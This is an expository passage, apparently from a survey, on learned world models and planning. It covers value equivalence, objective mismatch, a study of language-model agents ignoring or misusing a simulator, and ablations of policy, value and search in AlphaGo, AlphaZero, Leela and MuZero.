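If only charging matters, the flight is worth 9 on average in both worlds. A model that merges the pads into a single outcome, "charged", with probability 0.9, also gives 9. It doesn't predict where the drone will be, but no decision depends on that. If the phone users then gather near the north pad, the flight is worth 8 in the first world and 2 in the second, and the merged model can't be used to calculate either value.

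Grimm and colleagues prove that each new policy or value function can only shrink the set of adequate models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left. A value function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds no new constraint, so the size of the set depends on how varied the functions are. This fits with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Each new goal brings its own value function, so an agent with many goals has little room for a model that differs from the true one.

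One practical reason to leave things out is that a model of limited size may use its capacity on details that don't matter if it tries to predict everything. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also points out this risk in classical model learning. Grimm and colleagues trained small models either to fit the observed transitions or to produce the right value updates, then had an agent use them to plan in simple tasks such as moving through four rooms or catching a falling object. The models trained on value updates led to better policies, especially when the models were smallest. Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero's learned model as value equivalent too, but only experiments can show how well it evaluates unfamiliar policies.

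### Models that nobody trained to predict

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, trained a model using only the reward its agent earned, with no separate reward for accurate predictions. At each step, the agent received the real observation with a fixed probability. Otherwise it received the model's output, generated from the previous observation and action, and nothing indicated which it had received.

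One test was a standard control task in which a cart has to swing up a hinged pole and keep it upright. The agent learned to do this while seeing only 10% of the frames, and at 5% it still succeeded about half the time. Freeman and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the learned model and moved them to the real task. Many could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. One such model had the balance point wrong, so its pole came to rest at a slant. This error matters little if the agent occasionally sees the real pole, because balancing needs only small corrections. Swinging the pole up is harder, and the model had learned that better. Agents that saw many more of the frames didn't need a model for this task and didn't learn one.

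The same pattern appeared in a grid where the agent collected apples and avoided fires. A typical model learned to predict the result of moving down or right but not up or left, and this was enough for the task. So prediction can emerge from reward alone, but it covers roughly what the task requires.

Some tasks require an agent to model almost nothing about the world. Freeman and colleagues describe a "silly" strategy for keeping an already upright pole balanced. One can invent random physics for the pole, find a controller that works under it, and use that controller on the real pole. This works for a wide variety of invented physics, even though any pole length inferred from the model would be meaningless.

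### Accurate models and good control

Most model-based agents still learn by fitting observed transitions, in the hope that a more accurate model will lead to better actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* with 1,000 models of the cart and pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They measured how well each model predicted the next state and how much reward an agent earned by planning with it. Better predictions tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but they found no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of possible states.

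They then tampered with a good cart-and-pole model on purpose. Its planner earned a reward of 176, close to expert level. An optimizer adjusted the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible, with a large penalty if the predictions got worse. The reward dropped to 98 while the predictive score slightly improved. The two models produced similar plans except around one moment, where a small error changed the outcome. An average over many predictions barely registers such an error. (The planner makes matters worse if it seeks out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, as Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, warn.)

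The tampering proves that an accurate model can lead to bad plans, but not that ordinary training often produces such models. However, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey, also reports that predictive accuracy often fails to correlate with the quality of actions. Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to transitions near the best known path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance, and models trained only on states very close to the path did worse because they couldn't handle small deviations. An agent with a single task can often perform adequately despite the mismatch, but according to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), fixing it becomes critical when the environment changes.

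Experience with real systems suggests that a model should predict more than rewards. Researchers at Google found in 2020 that agents which plan from images do better if their models predict future images as well as rewards. This is consistent with value equivalence, because a model can predict the rewards in its training data correctly and still be wrong about the futures that a planner later evaluates.

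A model's reward error can reveal little about how well an agent can plan with it. Measurements from July 2026 illustrate this for TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, in five sizes on a running task for the simulated cheetah. The error in predicted reward was between 0.028 and 0.091 for all five, and the largest model, with 317 million parameters, had the highest error by only a small margin. Yet planning with that model failed almost completely, with a return of 0.9. The difference was obvious in a test that rolled each model forward several steps and compared observable parts of the predicted situation with the real one. The largest model's error was 2.62, while a cluster of the others had errors between 0.28 and 0.36. Five models on one task are too few for a general rule, but here a check on predicted rewards alone would have made the largest model look nearly normal.

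### A simulator that agents rarely used

Even perfect predictions are useless to an agent that doesn't consult them or can't make sense of them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator as an optional tool to nine vision-language models (language models that also accept images) from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate to a place, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes to target squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so the agent could try an action there and see exactly what would happen before deciding what to do.

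Qian and colleagues tested agents under three conditions: the agents didn't know about the simulator, could choose to use it, or were instructed to simulate before acting. When use was optional, the share of cases with at least one simulation ranged from 7% for a small Qwen model to 99.6% for Llama-4-Maverick, with GPT-5 at 21%. On questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it, and six of the other models used it in less than 10% of cases.

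Access to the simulator mostly hurt performance. Average success on the four agent tasks fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, by one and two percentage points respectively. Llama-4-Maverick, which used the tool almost always, dropped from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 gained more on individual tasks, with its success on the frozen lake rising from 77% to 89%. Average accuracy on the image questions barely changed. Forcing the agents to simulate led to larger losses, and average performance fell on every agent task.

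The simulator's predictions on the agent tasks were correct, so the failures came from how the agents used them. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the failures, and found that many agents misread the simulation results or kept replanning without making progress. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often. This is weak evidence that extra calls do harm, since a confused agent on a hard problem is likely to run more simulations anyway. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, because the task stayed the same and only access to the simulator changed.

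In a chess program, a search procedure written by programmers decides which moves to try in the model and how to combine the results. The language models had to make these decisions themselves, without being trained to. They often simulated only the action they already favored, looking for confirmation. In the tree of moves A and B, an agent that did this would examine the replies to A and learn that A is worth only 0.2, but it would not learn that B is worth 0.45. Qian and colleagues recommend that agents propose several options, simulate each and compare the outcomes, which is close to what tree search does.

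## Chess and Go: policy, value and search measured separately

The rules of chess and Go are a perfect world model, so a program that has them can predict exactly what each move does to the board. When it plays badly, the cause is its policy, its value function or the amount of search.

With unlimited time, a program would need only the rules, because it could search every line to the end of the game. Policy and value networks make up for the search a program doesn't have time to do, so how much they help depends on how much it searches.

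Perfect prediction achieves very little when time is short. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) included a plain Monte Carlo tree search in a chess tournament. The search gave every move the same prior probability and scored positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. With 100 simulations per move, it finished 1,435 Elo points behind a program that ran the same number of simulations but took its prior and its evaluations from a trained network. By the Elo formula, the plain search would score about one point in 3,900 games against that program.

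### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero learns its policy and its value function by playing against itself. It has one network with two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head predicts the result of the game. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the loop as used for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method:

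1. The program plays games against itself and runs a tree search before every move, with the policy head as prior and the value head as evaluator.
2. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, and later the result of the game.
3. The policy head learns to reproduce the visit shares, and the value head learns to predict the result.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

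The policy head's training minimizes a quantity that *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) writes as

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits that move $a$ received and $p(a)$ is the probability that the policy head gave it. In the tree of moves A and B, suppose the policy head gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, but the search finds the refutation of A and spends 85 of its 100 simulations on B. The loss is then 1.08. It reaches its minimum of 0.42 when the policy head gives A 0.15 and B 0.85, and the next search of this position starts with B as the favorite.

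Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls this process amplification. The network plays better with search than without it, so it can learn from its own searches. This training requires no human games, and the only outside judgment is the rule that determines who won.

Because the policy head learns from these searches, switching them off in a finished program removes search only from the moment of play.

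### Removing parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, is easier to take apart because its policy and value networks were separate. The policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts. The value network learned to predict the winner of games that a stronger version of the policy played against itself. AlphaGo also evaluated positions with rollouts, in which a fast, weak policy plays the game to the end and the rules determine the winner. In 2016 its developers held a tournament between versions with different parts, each with five seconds per move:

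| Prior | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Policy network | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Policy network | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| Simple patterns | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| Simple patterns | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Policy network, no search | No | No | 1,517 |
| Simple patterns | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Compared with the full program, the version without the policy network was rated 813 points lower, the one without rollouts 713 lower, and the one without the value network 474 lower. Each difference measures how much better a part was than whatever replaced it, so the figures don't show that the policy mattered more than evaluation. The value network and the rollouts both evaluated positions, so removing one left the other in place. The version without the policy network instead used a prior that took little compute and was based on local patterns.

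Which of the two evaluators is stronger depends on the prior. The value network alone was 198 points stronger than rollouts alone when simple patterns supplied the prior, but 239 points weaker when the policy network did.

The policy network without search was 1,373 Elo points weaker than the full program. We can't divide this gap neatly between search and evaluation, because a search can't choose between moves without some way to score the positions they lead to.

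AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, dropped the human games and the rollouts and combined policy and value in a single network. Its rating was 3,055 when it played the move with the highest probability without searching, and 5,185 with search. At a gap of 2,130 points, the version without search would be expected to score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with it. No tournament could measure this directly, so the estimate depends on results against opponents of intermediate strength. Search also seems to keep helping after a long training run. In *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, doubling the number of simulations still added about 200 points to the final model's rating. *ELF OpenGo* attributes this to the network's limited capacity.

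### AlphaZero and Leela without search

For chess, the most useful comparison comes from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They tested AlphaZero and Leela in three versions, in a tournament with 400 games per pair of programs:

| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
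| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, Elo | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

The policy-only version plays the move that the policy head rates highest. The value-only version evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best position for itself. With search, AlphaZero is 693 Elo points stronger than its policy alone and 478 points stronger than its value function alone, so it should score 98% in a match against the first and 94% against the second. For Leela, the gaps are 566 and 440 points.

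"Value only" is a slightly misleading name, because this version also needs the rules to work out what each move leads to. It is a one-move-deep search without pruning, and it runs the network about 30 times per move, once for each legal option, while the policy-only version runs it once. On Ruoss and colleagues' hardware, AlphaZero took 127 milliseconds per move with value only and 4.5 with policy only. Leela's value-only version took about as long as Leela's full search (117 and 116 milliseconds) because it evaluated the positions one after another. The value function's lead over the policy, 215 points in AlphaZero and 126 in Leela, therefore comes partly from looking one move ahead and computing more.

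How much of AlphaZero's strength comes from search therefore depends on what we count as search. We could attribute all 693 Elo points to search, or attribute 215 to evaluation with a little search and 478 to deeper search guided by the policy. The answer also depends on the quality of the network. Leela's value-only version is just 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations, which would give it an expected score of about 43%. The two networks differ in size, design and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which improvement made up for the reduced search.

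### Learning values or copying moves

Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks without self-play. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine that relies on search, score every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict those scores. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached 2,299 in the tournament and a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. This network was 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish it learned from.

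Smaller networks with nine million parameters let them compare three things to learn:

| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of each legal move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| The value of a position | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Predicting action-values works best when the networks are trained on the same games, but it also gives the network more examples. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the games provide about 30 times as many action-values as positions. In the last column, each network is trained on 40 million examples. Action-values then lose their lead over state-values, but both still beat the network trained to copy moves by about 250 points, an expected score of 81%.

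The tie is interesting because a state-value network gets the next position from the rules, while an action-value network has to work out what the move does by itself. At least for one move, it apparently learned enough about the rules to make up for not having them. (It still picks from a list of legal moves that the rules supply.)

Training on copied moves probably worked less well because a label such as "knight to f3" doesn't indicate whether the second-best move was almost as good or would have lost the game. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on probabilities for all moves would largely close the gap, but they didn't test it. AlphaZero's policy learns from such probabilities, so its deficit must have other causes, one of which is that the value-only version looks one move ahead.

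The networks also had two weaknesses that their scores on single moves would not reveal. First, the evaluator scored every forced win as 100%, so it rated a checkmate in three moves no higher than one in five. As a result, the program could keep switching plans in a winning position and never finish the game. Second, the networks saw only the current position, so they could not tell when a move would cause a draw by repeating a position for the third time. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetitions. They also made an exception to the program's "searchless" play by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five looked certain to win.

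### A language model in all three roles

Schultz and colleagues trained one model to do all three jobs. The 2.7-billion-parameter model uses the architecture of Google's Gemini language models, but it learned only from games written as text and can't hold a conversation. It can write out the position that results from a move, and list the legal moves in a position with an estimated chance of winning for each. A tree search then uses the model as world model and evaluator, and turns the same estimates into a policy prior.

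It is an almost perfect world model. It updated the board correctly in practically every position from a set of Lichess puzzles and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions that were very unlikely to occur in a real game. If an answer is in the wrong format, the search gives that branch a value of minus infinity and avoids it. This doesn't catch incorrect positions that are properly formatted, but such errors were rare.

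| Simulations per move | Elo in the chess tournament | Gain over no search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | |
| 100 | 1,435 | 68 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 175 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 266 |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 340 |

With 2,000 simulations, the program would score about 88% against the model without search. Schultz and colleagues also convert these ratings to a public scale, which gives 2,923 without search and 3,209 with it. They warn that the figures for the searching versions are inaccurate, because the public ratings come from fast games that those versions would be too slow to play.

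The model gives probabilities for 64 ranges of winning chances. Using the average of this distribution instead of its most likely range raised the program's rating without search by 50 points, almost as much as the first 100 simulations did. A risky sacrifice may have a good chance of winning and a good chance of losing, and the most likely range leaves out one of them.

The balance is very different in simpler games. Learned judgment adds less where games are short and a plain search already plays fairly well. In Connect Four, the model without search was only 98 points better than the plain tree search, and adding 100 simulations to the model brought another 244. In Hex, where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, the model without search was 713 points better than the plain search, and 100 simulations added 171. The Hex search used the real rules because the model had not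 learned to update the board well enough.

When one model fills all three roles, a good move that it underrates gets both a low prior and a low value, so the search is less likely to discover the mistake. Schultz and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing in a small equal probability for every legal move. AlphaZero's two heads also share most of a network, but they learn from different targets and can disagree.

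In a further experiment, the model learned to write out a small search tree as text before choosing a move. In one position it first rated a quiet move highest, then examined the replies and found the only winning move, a capture. It played better with larger trees. The search happens inside the model's answer, but still as explicit steps that a person can read.

### Exchanging training for search

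Jones measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how much the agents on the largest board searched, from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move, until the search was down to a single position.

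Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He explains the result by saying that search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. But training happens once and search happens on every move, so an agent that plays millions of games can spread its training compute over all of them.

Agents of equal strength can therefore lose very different amounts of ability without search, from possibly none for a heavily trained agent to most of it for a lightly trained one. Jones's numbers come from boards small enough for his best agents to match perfect play, so the rate at which training substitutes for search could be quite different in chess or Go.

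### Looking ahead inside the network

If training can replace search, the network might have learned to search internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in the policy of Leela's T82 network, which Ruoss and colleagues also tested. T82 is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that T82 solved and a weaker network didn't, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them.

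They first changed a detail of the position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the right move became wrong. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced one square's activations with those from the changed position. Near the middle of the network, the square the player would move to on their second move, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its activations reduced the log odds of the right first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the unrelated squares had an average effect of 0.55.

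Two other tests supported this result. One part of the network often carries information from the landing square of that later move to the landing square of the first. Setting a single number in this part to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple classifier that read the activations predicted where the player's next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

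This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it, but not yet that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh counting both players' moves, though the seventh was barely detectable. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other. The effects varied a great deal with the type of position, so the network doesn't seem to use one search procedure for all positions.

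*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, April 2026) examines how separate the calculations for different moves are in BT4, a newer Leela network. The researchers broke the network's activity into many small features and listed the 100 most important ones for each move. For the two highest-rated moves in a position, the lists overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. That is a kind of comparison, but a tree search also uses the result of one line to decide where to look next, and the low overlap doesn't show that BT4 does this.

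In one of their examples, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but BT4 gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture. When they removed a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. A program that used the rules to look one move ahead would have found the checkmate in both positions.

### Correct solutions that the policy discards

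Sandmann and colleagues found that such failures are common in T82's policy, often after an earlier layer has produced the right move. They read off the move that the network would output if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output didn't. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. Almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

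In 97.0% of the same positions, the value head correctly rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the policy's move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training target would have been right as well. The evaluator could have corrected these policy failures, but the network doesn't use its value output to compute its policy output. These failures probably account for part of the value-only version's lead in the table of AlphaZero and Leela.

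Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the policy replaced it with a quiet move in about two thirds. When they shifted the network's activations toward giving less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. But with the same shift it also solved 34.4% of another set that no layer had solved, so the shift may work partly by making the network more aggressive in general. Aggressive play succeeds much more often in puzzles than in ordinary games.

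With enough search, the full engine recovers the solutions discarded in unusual positions, but it needs more simulations than it would if it took its prior from the second-to-last layer. In ordinary positions, where the policy already gets the puzzle right, the last layer reduces the number of simulations needed.

### Unfamiliar boards and a different goal

A network that had learned to calculate as a search-based chess engine does should also cope with positions unlike those in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, October 2025) tested this with a 270-million-parameter network trained to copy Stockfish's moves. The training data excluded all positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens.

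| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with piece combinations absent from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Starting positions with shuffled pieces (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to four rooks and fifteen knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's ability to play legal moves declined much less than its ability to play good ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many moves are legal and Stockfish ranks only one first. In the Chess960 starting positions, several moves are about equally good, and the network chose one of Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. On the boards full of knights, it did so only 13.8% of the time, which is harder to explain this way.

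In whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Against the people and programs on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents can't use their memorized openings in Chess960 either, while an engine that searches plays both games the same way. But the Lichess rating of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in Chess960, mostly against other programs.

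The hardest test was Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network made legal moves 96% of the time but came last. The strange board seems to have hurt it more than Black's new goal did, even though that goal makes the values behind its training moves wrong for Black. The network won 76 of 250 games as Black and only 31 as White, whose goal is still checkmate. Perhaps the new goal did less harm because capturing pieces is usually a good idea under both goals.

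Ordinary Stockfish couldn't play Horde because it aims for checkmate, which is impossible against an opponent without a king. Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, a version whose programmers had added the variant's rules. A programmer can change the explicit winning condition in an engine that searches. The network that copied moves had no such condition, so it would have needed retraining to pursue the new goal.

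## MuZero: what planning adds and what pruning prevents

AlphaZero gets the rules of chess or Go from its programmers. Its successor MuZero learns a world model from experience, so it can play video games as well as board games. MuZero's search therefore relies on learned predictions as well as learned evaluations, and either can be wrong.

### Three learned functions

Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero from three functions, which learn together:

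1. The representation function turns the observations so far (board positions or screen images) into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers: $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a policy prior and a value: $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

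The search uses the representation function once, at the root. For each new branch, it calls the dynamics function to compute the state the action leads to, then the prediction function to evaluate that state and guide the choice of the next action.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its starting point, and feeds in the actions that actually followed. At each of $K = 5$ predicted steps, and at the start, it compares its outputs with three targets:

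$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right]$$

The three losses $\ell$ measure the errors in predicted reward, value and policy. The reward target $u$ is the reward the agent received, and the policy target $\pi$ is each action's share of the search visits, as in AlphaZero. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state after them, all discounted. No term compares the hidden state with the real screen or board, so the model only has to predict rewards, values and policies.

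MuZero also relies on the policy prior to exclude illegal moves below the root of the search tree, where AlphaZero uses the rules. This works because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In the board game Gomoku, the pictures were accurate for legal positions but became blurry after illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point.

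MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and beat the previous best agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, it performed as well as a search that used the real rules, even when both searched for about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, the benefit of search leveled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy played well without any search.

### Search for learning, collecting data and acting

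MuZero uses search for three purposes: to provide the policy's training targets, to pick actions during training (which determines the situations the agent learns from), and to pick the finished agent's actions. Hamrick and colleagues trained variants that use search for only some of these purposes, ten times on each of eight tasks. The tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Ms. Pacman with changing mazes (Minipacman), Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board, and three simulated bodies: a double pendulum that has to swing upright (Acrobot), a running cheetah, and a humanoid that has to stand up. A score of 0% corresponds to an untrained network and 100% to full MuZero.

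| Variant | Deep search for training targets | Search picks actions in training | Search picks actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Variants that don't use deep search to compute targets look one step ahead instead. Compared with One-Step, better targets alone add about 22 points, better data alone add 20, and both together add 44. The two benefits seem to be largely independent, and a statistical test found no sign of an interaction. But One-Step's model learned to predict only one step, while the others learned to predict five, so some of the first 20 points may come from training the model on longer predictions rather than from search.

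The medians hide large differences between tasks. In this table, the tasks that depended least on search at test time come first:

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
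| 9×9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |

Only Acrobot and Go depended heavily on search at test time. Without it, the Acrobot score fell by two thirds, and the Go agent's win rate against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, fell from 72% to 40%. Scores on the other six tasks fell by at most about 12 points.

Success in Sokoban and Acrobot depended on different parts of the training search. In Sokoban, the Data variant used search to pick its moves during training but learned its policy from one-step targets, and it solved nothing. In Acrobot, the Learn variant learned from deep-search targets but earned no reward. It earned some when Hamrick and colleagues also trained its model to reconstruct observations, which suggests that the original model was too poor to plan with. The extra training changed little on the other tasks where they tried it. All variants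 kept the settings chosen for full MuZero, so the weaker ones might do somewhat better with settings tuned for them.

### How much search is enough to learn from

The search used in training can be shallow. Hamrick and colleagues limited its depth and then tested the resulting policies without search. Depth made little difference on most tasks, and looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in those two games and in Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but hurt in Minipacman. A simpler search, which used the selection formula only at the root and sampled actions from the policy below that, did as well as the full version everywhere except in Go. More simulations in training generally helped, but very large numbers hurt on many tasks.

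Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero could learn Ms. Pacman with only six simulations per move, too few to try all eight possible actions. When they removed search and trained the same network with Q-learning, a model-free method, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Search is useful for training as long as it usually does slightly better than the current policy, even if it doesn't find the best action.

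### Choosing by policy, value or tree search

Better play also produces better data, which makes it hard to tell how much of an agent's performance comes from its training targets. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, avoided this problem by training MuZero only on recordings of DQN, a model-free agent, playing 46 Atari games for 200 million frames each. They tested the networks with three ways of choosing an action: sampling from the policy, taking the action with the highest value, or running a tree search. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to the DQN agent that produced the recordings.

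| Training of the policy | Steps the model learns to predict | Choose by policy | Choose by value | Choose by tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 (no model) | 60.6 | 92.2 | – |
| Imitation | 1 | 61.4 | 105.0 | 137.3 |
| Imitation | 5 | 54.0 | 159.2 | 169.7 |
| Imitation of good actions only | 5 | 155.6 | 153.0 | 172.5 |
| Search-improved targets | 5 | 203.2 | 239.9 | 265.3 |

The scores are medians over the games. In the last row, MuZero repeatedly searched from the recorded situations with its latest network and trained the policy to match the resulting visit shares. In every row, the value function learned from the recorded rewards, using the same kind of target.

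Each row compares ways of using the same network. With imitation and a five-step model, choosing actions by value instead of by policy nearly triples the score, from 54.0 to 159.2. The policy copies DQN's mistakes, and sampling from it sometimes picks a worse action by chance, whereas the value function can give low values to actions that led to low rewards. A full tree search adds only another 10.5 points. With search-improved targets, the policy already reflects much of this information, so choosing by value adds only 36.7 points, and tree search adds another 25.4.

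The columns show the effect of training. Learning to predict five steps instead of one raises the score for choosing by value from 105.0 to 159.2, even though this method looks only one step ahead. The longer predictions must therefore have improved the network itself. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that they act as a useful extra training task. Search may therefore not account for the whole gap between One-Step and the other variants in the earlier experiment.

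Training the policy on search-improved targets also raises the score when the agent chooses actions by value, from 159.2 to 239.9. The policy and the value function share most of a network, so better training for one apparently helps the other. Part of what looks like the evaluator's contribution therefore comes from search during training.

Imitating only good actions improves the policy by about 100 points, but tree search improves by less than three points when it uses this policy as its prior. A policy that plays poorly can still guide a search well, at least in Atari. Even a plain copy of DQN may steer the search toward common actions in the recordings, for which the value function had plenty of data.

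Using search only in training gives 203.2 points, compared with 169.7 for using it only at test time. Hamrick and colleagues also found that search contributes most during learning. In this experiment, the benefit came from better targets alone, since no agent collected new data.

### Perfect predictions, unreliable values

Errors in the learned model don't seem to be the main thing holding MuZero back. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with the real environment in trained agents, the median improvement over the standard agent was only about two percentage points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the simulator also gave the agent hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

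They then replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. It ignores the policy prior and picks the action with the highest value it has found. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when the search used the real environment as its world model.

Breadth-first search lacks the prior, and it also passes the highest value up the tree, whereas tree search passes an average. But Sokoban has five actions, and a breadth-first search of five steps evaluates each one once, so the average and the maximum are the same. The agent still did much worse than its policy did without search. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value function probably has large errors after actions that the policy rarely takes.

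Even errors that average zero can cause this. Suppose the policy's top action is worth 0.6 and four others are worth 0.3 each. The value function estimates the top action correctly, but its errors for the others are spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. Each worse action then has a 20% chance of getting a higher estimate than the top action. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a worse one more often than not.

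A policy prior can prevent this. If it assigns probability 0.9 to the favored action and 0.025 to each of the others, MuZero's selection formula (without its rescaling of values) selects none of the others in the first 400 simulations. The Sokoban agent ran only 25, so its search would never reach the misleading estimates. But it would also miss a good action among the others, even one with a true value of 0.9.

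Choosing by value sometimes works. AlphaZero's value-only version beats its policy at chess, and choosing by value mostly beat the policy in the Atari table above. The training data may explain the Atari result. The policy learned from recorded games played by a different agent, DQN, and a quarter of the time the game repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one. The value function was therefore trained on the outcomes of many actions that a good policy would avoid.

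### Where the learned model is accurate

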